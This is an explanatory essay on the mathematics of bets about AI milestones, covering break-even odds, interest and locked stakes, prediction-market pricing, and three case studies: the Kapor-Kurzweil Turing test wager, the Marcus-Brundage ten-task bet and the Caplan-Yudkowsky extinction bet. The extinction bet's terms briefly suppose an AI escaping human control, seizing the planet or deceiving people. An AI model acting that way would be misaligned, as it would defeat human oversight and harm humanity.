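# Designing bets on AI milestones: interest rates, expected value and sincere belief

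## What the odds of a bet say about a probability

A bet on an AI milestone is an agreement between two people who disagree about what artificial intelligence will do by some date. One of them pays if the milestone arrives in time, and the other pays if it does not. Since 2002, forecasters have made or publicly offered such bets on subjects including AI systems' scores on standard tests, economic growth and human extinction. The odds sometimes come close to measuring how strongly each side believes its forecast. How close they come depends on some simple arithmetic and on who holds the money until the bet is settled.

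### Belief as a betting price

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the idea its modern form. Ramsey (1926) thought betting was a fundamentally sound way to measure a person's degree of belief, though he saw its limits. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, defined a person's probability for an event by the price they would put on a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The person must name one price and be ready either to buy or to sell the ticket at that price. If the price is 30 cents, their probability for the event is 30%.

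Whoever names the price must be ready to buy or sell at it, because they may then have to buy if the price is too high or sell if it is too low. The philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson include the same condition in their summary of the betting interpretation, where a bet is fair for a person only if that person would take either side.

Prices of this kind must also be consistent with one another. Suppose someone prices a ticket on "the milestone arrives in the 2030s" at 30 cents, a ticket on "it arrives in the 2040s" at 30 cents, and a ticket on "it arrives in one of those two decades" at 50 cents. An opponent can sell them the two single tickets for 60 cents, buy the combined ticket for 50, and keep 10 cents whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains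 that a person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their prices break the rules of probability.

The same article lists ways in which the definition can fail. A person may refuse to bet at all, or may buy only at 20 cents and sell only at 40, so that no single price represents their belief. *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability* (Elliot, 2019) adds that the definition often fails when people can anticipate the direction of the bet. This matters for bets on AI because the two forecasters nearly always know which side each will take, so neither has to name a price at which they would happily take either side.

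### The break-even probability

Call the person who bets on the milestone the believer, and the other the sceptic. The believer risks a stake S (what the believer loses if the milestone fails to arrive) to win an amount W. The odds are W to S: a stake of $100 to win $300 is a bet at 3 to 1. If the believer gives the milestone a probability p, the expected value of the bet, meaning the average of its results weighted by their probabilities, is

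pW − (1 − p)S.

When a bettor works this out from their own probabilities, the expected gain is their edge. Setting it to zero gives pW = (1 − p)S, hence p(S + W) = S, and the break-even probability is

p = S/(S + W).

A believer who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even if the milestone has a 25% chance of arriving. A believer who puts that chance at 40% has an expected gain of $60, since 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = 60. The sceptic risks $300 to win $100, and so breaks even if the milestone has a 75% chance of not arriving. A sceptic who puts that chance at 85% has an expected gain of $40. Both take the bet because each expects to gain by their own estimate.

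An outsider who knows only the terms learns only that the believer's probability is at least 25% and the sceptic's is at most 25%. A believer at 26% and a believer at 95% would sign the same contract. The odds of 3 to 1 mark a point somewhere between the two beliefs, and where they fall may depend on who bargained harder, so it is a mistake to read them as the believer's own forecast. Prices on prediction markets (exchanges where many people trade tickets like de Finetti's) have a similar weakness. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) recounts the economist Charles Manski's 2006 finding that, under some assumptions, a price only partly identifies the traders' average belief.

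The size of a stake can carry more information than the odds. Gwern's essay *Prediction Markets* quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that a man may be sure enough of his opinion to bet one ducat on it but not ten. The essay pairs this with the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing what share of one's money to bet so that it grows fastest over many bets. At even money, where S and W are equal, a bettor who is 60% confident should stake 20% of their funds, so a 20% stake would suggest a belief of 60%. This inference works only if the bettor follows the rule and the observer knows how much money the bettor has.

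According to a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a culture of betting, the usual norm is that people should generally accept a bet that their stated beliefs make profitable, or else change those beliefs until it no longer is. By that standard, a person who turns down a bet that risks $100 to win $300 has shown that they think the probability of winning is below 25%. The entry allows exceptions, such as doubt about payment. For bets that run for years, a bigger exception is the cost of tying up the stake.

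### Who holds the money

Bettors can handle the money in three ways.

In an unfunded bet, both sides only promise to pay, so each can invest their money as they like in the meantime. If both sums would fall due on the same day, interest doesn't change the break-even probability, S/(S + W), because a delay shrinks the present value of the loss, S, and the prize, W, by the same factor. The main weakness is that the bet relies on a promise that may have to hold for a decade.

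A funded bet removes most of that risk. Both sides hand their stakes to a third party, who pays the whole pot to the winner at settlement. But each side then has an opportunity cost, which is what its stake would have earned or achieved elsewhere.

In a prepaid bet, one side pays the other at the start and gets the money back with a premium if it wins. The payer gives up the use of the money to the recipient, who is much like a borrower.

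The opportunity cost of a funded bet is easy to add to the formula. Let T be the horizon, the number of years between making the bet and settling it, and let r be the yearly return that the bettor could get elsewhere. Left alone, the stake would grow to S(1 + r)^T. Locked in the bet, it turns into S + W with probability p and into nothing otherwise. The bettor breaks even when p(S + W) = S(1 + r)^T, so

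p = S(1 + r)^T/(S + W).

The table shows the result for an even-money bet over several horizons. It assumes a real interest rate (the return after inflation) of 5% a year and a pot that keeps pace with inflation but earns nothing more.

| Horizon | What $100 would have become | How sure each side must be | Smallest gap between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $105 | 52.5% | 5 points |
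| 5 years | $128 | 64% | 28 points |
| 10 years | $163 | 81% | 63 points |
| 14 years | $198 | 99% | 98 points |

Over five years, the believer must give the milestone a probability of at least 64%, and the sceptic must give it at most 36%. Over ten years, these thresholds become 81% and 19%. A stake left invested would double in a little over fourteen years, so in a bet longer than that, even someone certain of winning does better by not betting.

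If both bettors could earn the same return elsewhere, no other odds would make the bet work for the two of them. The believer needs a confidence of S(1 + r)^T/(S + W), the sceptic needs W(1 + r)^T/(S + W) on the opposite outcome, and the two always add up to (1 + r)^T. Changing the odds therefore lowers the confidence one bettor needs and raises the other's by the same amount. Their forecasts have to differ by at least (1 + r)^T − 1, the formula behind the last column of the table. Two people who put a milestone at 70% and 50% would both like an unfunded bet priced at 60%, but if their stakes are locked up for five years, no odds suit them both. Mild disagreements about distant milestones therefore produce no funded bets, so the absence of a bet is poor evidence that people agree.

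The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption about inflation. If the third party keeps the pot as plain cash, r should be the return before inflation. At 7%, the even-money thresholds rise to 70% over five years and 98% over ten. Interest on the pot lowers the thresholds. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (Kaufman, 2019) describes the rules of Long Bets, a registry for charitable wagers, under which both sides stake equal amounts and the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes plus half of the investment income. It compares such a bet with putting the money into a charitable fund. If both investments earn 5% a year, the donor has to be about 62% sure over ten years for the bet to send more to charity in expectation, which is far below 81% but still well above a half.

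Suppose instead that the sceptic prepays $100 and will receive $250 in ten years if the milestone has not arrived. At 5% interest, $100 would grow to $163 in that time, which is 65% of $250, so the sceptic needs a 65% chance of winning to break even. The recipient can invest the $100 meanwhile, and expects to profit if the sceptic's chance of winning is below 65%. If both can earn (or would otherwise pay) the same rate, they have the same threshold, and one of them expects to profit at any other probability. If their rates differ, the bet is partly a loan, and one of them may want it for that reason alone.

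### Locked stakes on prediction markets

Prediction markets are mostly funded bets, and they show the same effect on a larger scale. Maresca gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a ticket she thinks is worth 60. She expects to gain 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond paying 4% a year would earn her more at much lower risk.

The two sides of a bet also tie up different amounts of money. A ticket that costs 20 cents and pays $1 ties up 20 cents for the buyer and 80 cents for whoever bets against it, so an expected gain of two cents is a 10% return for the buyer but only 2.5% for the other side. In a 2012 analysis, which Maresca summarises, Werner Antweiler argues that this difference pushes prices toward 50%, because fewer people find it worthwhile to correct a low price that should be lower or a high price that should be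 higher. In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found a bias in that direction in more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade, and it was worse for events further off.

The price of a near-certain bet can reflect the wait for payment as well as the probability. For months, tickets on the exchange Polymarket that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 traded at around 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming within the year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, offer another explanation: a buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of a year. They treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Correcting for that discount removed roughly 48 to 88% of the pattern in which near-certain tickets were cheaper the longer they had to run. They acknowledge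 that their method probably overstates the discount somewhat, since it counts any real doubt about those outcomes as part of the discount.

Polymarket and its rival Kalshi have begun to pay interest on some open positions. Maresca tested such payments in simulated markets whose traders were language models. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years moved prices by less than one percentage point, but it cut the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%. With interest, the share recovered to 62%. Simulated traders may not behave like people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their direction matches what the break-even formula predicts. The main effect of locking up a stake is to keep people from betting.

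### What else can move the odds

Even when nobody has to lock up any money, several things can separate the odds that a person accepts from what the person believes.

Risk aversion is the most familiar reason that the odds a person accepts can differ from their probability. For most people, losing half their savings would matter more than gaining the same amount. Someone who values money on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of wealth counts the same, must be about 63% sure of winning to accept an even-money bet of half their wealth. For a bet of a hundredth of their wealth, the figure is barely above 50%. De Finetti therefore proposed keeping the sums small, but Ramsey had already noted that people may not bother about trifles.

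Bets also carry counterparty risk, the risk that the loser does not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mention the view that a bet's fair price measures the chance that the event happens and the prize is also paid. If a bettor would pay after losing but sees only an 80% chance that the other side would, the break-even probability of an even-money bet rises from 50% to 56%.

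Money can also be worth more in one outcome than in the other, which economists call a state-dependent value of money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when he could not have spent it. Some bets on AI have a milder version of this problem, because money might be worth less to its owner after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives. If a dollar won is worth half as much to the bettor as a dollar lost, a bet at even money breaks even when the probability of winning is 67%.

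Wanting to be seen betting usually has the opposite effect. People can bet publicly to show confidence, draw attention to an argument, or even feign an opinion. (The writers Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander later disagreed about whether bets reveal beliefs at all.) If the publicity is worth $20 to someone who stakes $100 at even money, they break even at a 40% chance of winning, so they can rationally bet on an outcome they think probably won't happen.

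## Two bets on human-level AI paid to charity: Kapor and Kurzweil, Marcus and Brundage

In some well-known bets on AI, the loser's stake goes to a charity that the winner chooses. What a bettor stands to gain therefore depends on how much they prefer their own charity to the other person's, and on what would have happened to the money without the bet. Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil made a bet of this kind on human-level AI in 2002, and Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made another in 2024. Both bets are still open.

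### The Turing test wager

Kapor, a software entrepreneur, has bet Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, that no computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a machine and try to identify the machine. The wager was the first entry on Long Bets, the charitable registry. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists stakes of $20,000, presumably $10,000 each, since the registry allows only equal stakes. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

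Kapor argues that people learn most of what they know by having a body and living in the world, and that they never write most of it down. A machine that learned from scanned books would lack that knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the gap by asking about it. Kurzweil expects computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to understand the brain well enough to copy its methods within thirty years. He also thinks no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. The test is a proxy milestone, a measurable event that stands in for something vaguer. If Kurzweil is wrong about tricks, a machine could pass the test and win him the bet without settling what the two men really disagree about.

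*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three runs the test. Each man sits on it or names a delegate, and those two choose a third member who holds a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, the non-profit behind Long Bets, picks someone. The committee then appoints three judges and three human candidates whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the machine and all three people by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. The candidates may invent their life histories.

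Afterwards each judge labels every candidate as human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates.

The ranking condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, a machine would meet the condition only 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. Every session includes at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many a machine must pass. If one pass is enough, a machine that every judge calls human but ranks at random has about a 92% chance of succeeding over three trials. If it must pass all three, the chance is about 18%. The committee would have to set the number before the final session, and by then each side would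 probably know which number it preferred.

The timetable gives Kurzweil one advantage. He, another committee member or the foundation can call a session before 2029, and he wins the bet if a computer passes any of them, whereas the bet simply continues after a failure. Two rules limit this advantage somewhat. A committee member who calls an early session must find the money for it, and the foundation need not run more than two sessions before the last.

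### Where the wager stands in 2026

No session under these rules appears to have taken place, and the bet has no result yet. But people have claimed several times that a machine passed some Turing test, including a chatbot called Eugene Goostman in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He had bet $10,000 and famously predicted that a machine would pass, so his criticism of the chatbot is some evidence that he wants to win on the terms he agreed to.

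A much better claim came from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, later published in *PNAS*. Their participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a computer system at the same time, then said which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that in the same study Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, and the older GPT-4o scored 21%.

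The models did far worse without the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus points out that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA, and he attributes the result mostly to tricks. If he is right, Kurzweil may yet win the bet in a way that undermines his argument for why passing would matter.

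The interviews in the wager last 24 times as long as the chats in this experiment, so a judge has far more time to catch a mistake. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran a three-player test with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They conclude that it is premature to claim that a model has passed. But their keywords include GPT-4, which suggests that they tested an older model than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not be the only reason the two results differ.

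Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that a machine would pass this test, based on 524 forecasters. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* showed 60%. That market uses play money and pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. In November 2025, a market listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* put the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at 52%. Some of the difference may come from doubt about whether anyone will organise 24 hours of interviews per trial and declare a winner, rather than doubt about what the machines can do.

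### What Long Bets does to a stake

Besides equal stakes, the rules of Long Bets require at least $200 from each side and a term of at least two years. Both sides pay at the start. The money counts as a donation to the Long Now Foundation and goes into an investment fund. The foundation keeps half of the growth as its fee, and the other half goes to the winner's charity. Finney (2002), in *Long Bets Foundation*, described the same even odds and fee in the month before Kapor and Kurzweil published their rules, when the minimum stake was $1,000. The charity requirement also keeps the registry legal under American gambling law, as Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

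To find the break-even probability, let g be what one dollar would grow to over the life of the bet. A donor who doesn't bet can invest the dollar and later give g to charity. (Someone who thinks that money does more good now than later would have a different comparison to make.) If the donor bets, the two dollars in the pot grow to 2g, of which 2(g − 1) is investment income. The foundation keeps half of the income, g − 1, and the winner's charity gets the remaining g + 1. With a probability p of winning, the donor breaks even when p(1 + g) = g, so

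p = g/(1 + g).

At a 7% annual return, a dollar grows to about $1.50 in 6 years, so the donor must be 60% sure of winning to break even. The break-even probability rises to 75% after 16 years. Over the 27 years of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, a dollar grows to $6.21 and the break-even probability is 86%.

If each man had invested $10,000 on his own at 7%, he would have had about $62,000 to give away in 2029. If he wins the bet, his charity gets about $72,000, only 16% more. If he loses, his charity gets nothing. The foundation keeps about $52,000 either way.

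*Long Bets by Confidence Level* gives break-even horizons of 6 years for someone who is 60% sure, 16 years at 75%, 32 years at 90% and 75 years at 99%. The first three agree with the formula. The last is slightly too long, since the formula gives about 68 years at a 7% rate.

These figures depend on the foundation taking its half once, at the end. Under the rules, half of the fund's growth is "drawn off", which could also mean every year. In that case a fund that earns 7% grows at only 3.5% for the bettors, and the lost growth compounds. If a dollar in the pot grows to h, the winner's charity gets 2h and the break-even probability is g/(2h). Gwern assumes, more pessimistically, that a cautious fund returns at most 3% a year after the fee while the stock market returns 7%. The table compares the three versions.

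| Horizon | Half of the income taken at the end | Half taken every year | Gwern's 3% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| 10 years | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| 16 years | 75% | 85% | 92% |
| 27 years | 86% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

On either of the less favourable assumptions, even a bettor who was certain in 2002 of winning would have sent more to charity by not betting. On the best assumption, Kurzweil still had to be at least 86% sure that a machine would pass and Kapor at least 86% sure that none would, so their forecasts had to be at least 72 points apart. The Metaculus forecast of 85%, made when most of the 27 years had passed and GPT-4.5 had already been built, is just below the 86% that Kurzweil needed at the start.

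Perhaps both men were that confident. Kapor wrote that he found it extremely difficult even to imagine a successful impersonation, and Kurzweil called his own timetable conservative. But we can infer their beliefs from the formula only if they wanted as much money as possible to reach their charities, and people who use Long Bets mostly seem to want something else. In a comment on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the programmer who wrote the registry's original software accepts the arithmetic but says that people make Long Bets to make a point in public, and that nobody does it to raise more for charity. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kevin Kelly, who founded the registry with Stewart Brand, likewise says its purpose is to encourage responsible predictions and long-term thinking.

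A bettor may also approve of the Long Now Foundation, in which case its share is not a pure loss. Suppose a bettor thinks that a dollar for the foundation does half as much good as a dollar for their own charity. The foundation gets g − 1 whoever wins, which this bettor values at (g − 1)/2. They break even when

p(1 + g) + (g − 1)/2 = g,

which gives p = 1/2 at any rate of return and over any horizon. So if the foundation keeps its half at the end, the required confidence over 27 years could be 86% or 50%, depending on an opinion about the foundation that neither man had to state.

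Even odds also obscure what the bettors believe. Long Bets defends them by arguing that a plain win or loss forces people to write clear terms. But Gwern notes that two people who put an event at 60% and 100% can't bet against each other at even odds, because both would want the same side. An offer of even odds also seems to be weak evidence of a careful forecast. In 2017, Gwern went through the registry's expired predictions and found more than three times as many false ones as true ones, although people who offer to bet at even odds should be right at least half the time. Few of the predictions had become bets. The registry then had 29 bets on record, and the outstanding stakes, excluding one very large bet, came to only about $42,000.

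### Letting the stakes grow

The very large bet was between the investor Warren Buffett and Ted Seides of Protégé Partners, over whether an index fund that tracks the S&P 500 would beat a selection of hedge funds in the ten years from 2008. They registered it with Long Bets but didn't leave the money in its fund. According to Gwern, the original $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond that was worth about $1 million by 2012, and the money then moved into shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company. Business Insider puts the stakes at $320,000 a side and the final payment to Buffett's charity at $2.2 million, which is a return of about 13% a year.

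When the pot earns what the bettors could have earned elsewhere, h equals g and the break-even probability goes back to 50%, however long the bet runs. If their pot had earned 7% for 27 years, Kapor and Kurzweil could have sent $124,000 to the winner's charity instead of $72,000. But they would have needed someone they trusted to hold the investments. In *Long Term Bets*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) thinks Long Bets makes the most sense for people who trust each other very little. For larger sums he has used a shared investment account, which gives the winner everything but still leaves some risk that the other person cheats or disappears.

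The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi now pay interest on some open positions, which partly offsets the return bettors give up while their money is tied up. If the pot in a funded, ten-year even-money bet earned 4% a year and the bettors could get 7% elsewhere, each would have to be 66% sure of winning, compared with 98% if the pot earned nothing. The 66% threshold is about the same as on Long Bets when the foundation takes its half at the end.

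### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They announced their bet on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Nobody holds the stakes in the meantime, so interest, which matters so much on Long Bets, doesn't affect this bet.

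The tasks come from two lists that Marcus had proposed earlier as tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability). The two men left out anything physical, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They expect four of the tasks of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions;
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
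- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.

Two more tasks would require an expert if a person did them. The system must write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.

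The remaining four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. The fourth is to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Eight out of ten is a demanding score because a system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the last four, including at least one prize-level task. A reader commenting on the announcement similarly complained that the prize-level tasks verge on superintelligence and that Marcus probably got a good deal. Marcus and Brundage nevertheless agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI.

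Marcus and Brundage must agree on a panel of judges, who will decide the result. The judges can consult anyone and take months. They can consider how general the successful systems are, since ten completely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. They are also to consider whether a task was feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had tried it. This favours Brundage, because he can get credit for a task that no system has performed.

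So the judges in this bet have a different job from those in Kapor and Kurzweil's. In the Turing test wager, people argue over the procedure in advance, and then the votes and rankings decide the result. Here the judges must decide whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer, or whether AI could have made a discovery that it didn't actually make. Room for judgment makes it less likely that a badly worded clause decides the bet, but it also makes the result harder to predict, which matters a great deal to Brundage at such lopsided odds. Suppose he is 95% sure that AI will really be able to do eight of the tasks, and thinks the judges have a 5% chance of being wrong whether it can or not. His chance of winning is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, which is just too low for him to expect to break even.

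Marcus and Brundage have amended the terms since the announcement. The biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. They narrowed it to proofs that rely on results found in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or in a limited amount of extra reading, with the limit not yet set. To succeed, a system would have to translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The authors call this a softening, and the scope is narrower, but a perfect score is hard to achieve. A system with a 95% chance of translating any given paper would translate all 20 only about 36% of the time.

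### What the pledge to donate leaves at stake

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 10/11 (about 91%). If he thought he had a 95% chance of winning, he would expect to gain $900, but at 90% he would expect to lose $200. Marcus breaks even if the chance that AI falls short is only 1 in 11 (about 9%), so he could reasonably accept the bet whether he put that chance at 10% or 99%. According to an update to the announcement, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's strong confidence and no lack of it on Marcus's part. That is fair, since almost any sceptic would accept 10 to 1 odds.

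Marcus and Brundage also pledge to donate their sums, $22,000 in total, whoever wins. The outcome affects only who chooses the charities. If Brundage wins, he still gives away his $20,000, but to a charity he has picked himself.

The value of this depends on how much Marcus and Brundage disagree about charities. Let f be the value Brundage places on a dollar given to Marcus's charity, relative to a dollar given to his own, so that f is 0 if he thinks Marcus's charity is worthless and 1 if he has no preference.

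Suppose first that both men would have given the same sums to their own charities without any bet. If Brundage wins, Marcus's $2,000 moves from Marcus's charity to Brundage's, a gain of 2,000(1 − f). If Brundage loses, his own $20,000 moves the other way, a loss of 20,000(1 − f). The factor (1 − f) cancels, so it changes the size of the bet but not the break-even probability, which stays at 10/11. At f = 0.5 the bet is worth the same to him as risking $10,000 to win $1,000, and at f = 1 nothing is at stake.

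The answer is different if Marcus would have kept his $2,000. The bet then brings new money into charity, some of which Brundage values even when he loses. Winning still gains him the full $2,000. Losing sends $22,000 to Marcus's charity in place of $20,000 to his own, a loss of 20,000 − 22,000f. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives

p = (10 − 11f)/(11(1 − f)).

At f = 0.5 this is 9/11, or about 82%.

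| Value of the rival's charity (f) | Effective stakes if both would have given anyway | Brundage's break-even in that case | His break-even if Marcus's $2,000 is new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 to win $2,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.25 | $15,000 to win $1,500 | 91% | 88% |
| 0.5 | $10,000 to win $1,000 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.75 | $5,000 to win $500 | 91% | 64% |

Once f passes 10/11, Brundage comes out ahead even if he loses, since the extra $2,000 outweighs his dislike of where the money goes. The threshold could be much lower for Marcus. Suppose he would have donated his $2,000 anyway and Brundage's $20,000 is the new money. If Marcus loses, Brundage's charity gets $22,000, whereas without the bet Marcus's charity would have received $2,000. Marcus still gains if he thinks Brundage's charity is more than 1/11 as good as his own. He could therefore have signed even if he was certain that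 AI would manage all ten tasks.

So neither man has to worry much about losing money if he is wrong. The announcement acknowledges this by describing the bet's purpose as contributing to public discussion through concrete predictions. Each man mainly risks damage to his reputation, a real loss that the odds don't measure.

In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. At that probability, and with no value placed on Marcus's charity, the bet would have cost Brundage's charity about $16,000 in expectation. Some of the individual tasks had much higher probabilities on the same page, though with two more years to complete them. It gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would translate arbitrary proofs. These forecasts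 date from the first weeks of a three-year bet, so they are a poor guide to its chances now.

After the Turing test results of 2025, Marcus wrote that none of the systems was anywhere near as intelligent as naive audiences might think. He attributed their success to people's habit of seeing intelligence in anything that copies human mannerisms. He could concede that a machine had "sort of" passed the Turing test without weakening his position in his own bet, because a five-minute chat isn't one of his ten tasks.

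## The Caplan-Yudkowsky bet on human extinction and its 2026 repeat

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so in 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, paid $100 in advance to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. If humans are still alive on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. In 2026 Caplan made the same bet with Greg Colbourn, who wants to pause AI development, paying $250 for a promise of $500 on the same date.

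The economist Garett Jones had described the design on Econlib (2012) as an "uninsurance policy", in which the pessimist collects a premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. In his example, the optimist pays $1 and gets back $2 after twelve years if the pessimist puts up collateral (property the optimist can seize after a default), or perhaps $4 without it. The annual returns are 5.9% and 12.2%. An optimist who would settle for a certain $2 breaks even on the unsecured deal if the chance of repayment is 50%, so much of the price in this example reflects the risk of default. Jones thought a pessimist's main obstacle was their own trustworthiness.

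### The terms and Yudkowsky's motive

Caplan published the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The central clause favours Caplan, because the world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky would still owe the $200 if an AI had taken permanent control of the planet or killed most of its people. He would also lose if everyone died in 2031.

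Other clauses deal with stranger cases:

- The world has ended if no biological humans remain on the surface and an AI outside human control is diverting most of the resources that humanity could ever have used, in space as well as on Earth, to things of little human value. In an unclear case, a third party decides and gives most weight to those resources, because they are what Yudkowsky cares about.
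- Caplan wins if a person who wants to end the world does so with an AI under their control. He doesn't win if somebody just builds an AI and turns it loose.
- If everyone still seems to be alive, both men ignore the possibility that they live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.
- If the official price index becomes unreliable, they choose another index or a third party, so that Caplan gets back about twice what he paid.
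- Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if they inherited more than $200 from him.

Some of these clauses specify who wins in cases where nobody would be left to pay. Caplan remarks that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended.

The terms also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets. In a comment on Caplan's original post, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the computer program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets. So Yudkowsky asked to bet him that AI would destroy the world before 2030, which put both Caplan's winning streak and Yudkowsky's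 losing streak on the side of survival.

He was at least half joking, and he warned that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability. But he added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's streak. Another commenter saw the $100 as cheap insurance, in case the streak had even a minuscule chance of affecting the outcome. Someone with that motive would accept almost any terms they could afford, whatever they thought of the odds.

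### From a yearly rate to a probability

If an optimist pays X now and gets back Y after T years, the yearly rate implied by the bet is

i = (Y/X)^(1/T) − 1.

Doubling over 13 years comes to 5.5% a year after inflation. Colbourn had less than four years, which makes his rate about 20%. It is 19% if Caplan paid him at the start of 2026 and 22% if he paid in the middle of the year.

It is tempting to turn these rates into probabilities. Let q be the chance that AI kills everyone before 2030, and let d be the yearly rate at which the pessimist discounts future money, so that a dollar due in 13 years counts as 1/(1 + d)^13 dollars today. Under the 2017 terms, the pessimist gets $100 now and repays $200 only if humanity survives. They break even when 100 = (1 − q) × 200/(1 + d)^13, which gives

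q = 1 − (1 + d)^13/2.

The table applies this formula to both bets, taking the horizon of the second as three and three-quarter years.

| Pessimist's yearly discount rate | Extinction probability needed for the 2017 terms | Extinction probability needed for the 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | none | 29% |

On this simple reading, a person who discounts money at 2% a year should accept the 2017 terms only if they think extinction is at least 35% likely. At a discount rate of 5%, a probability of 6% is enough.

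In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him before Colbourn did. He argues that pessimists should find his defeat even easier to foresee in 2026 than in 2017, because AI has developed much faster than most people expected. But for somebody who discounts at 5%, the probability of extinction needed to justify the bet has risen from 6% to 40%, so a pessimist could have become far more worried since 2017 and still sensibly turn down the 2026 terms.

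### Why the probability of extinction cancels

A pessimist who wants an extra $100 before the world ends can usually borrow it or take it out of savings. The simple reading leaves out these options because it compares the bet only with doing nothing. Extinction would wipe out a debt to a bank as well as a debt to Caplan, and it would make savings worthless.

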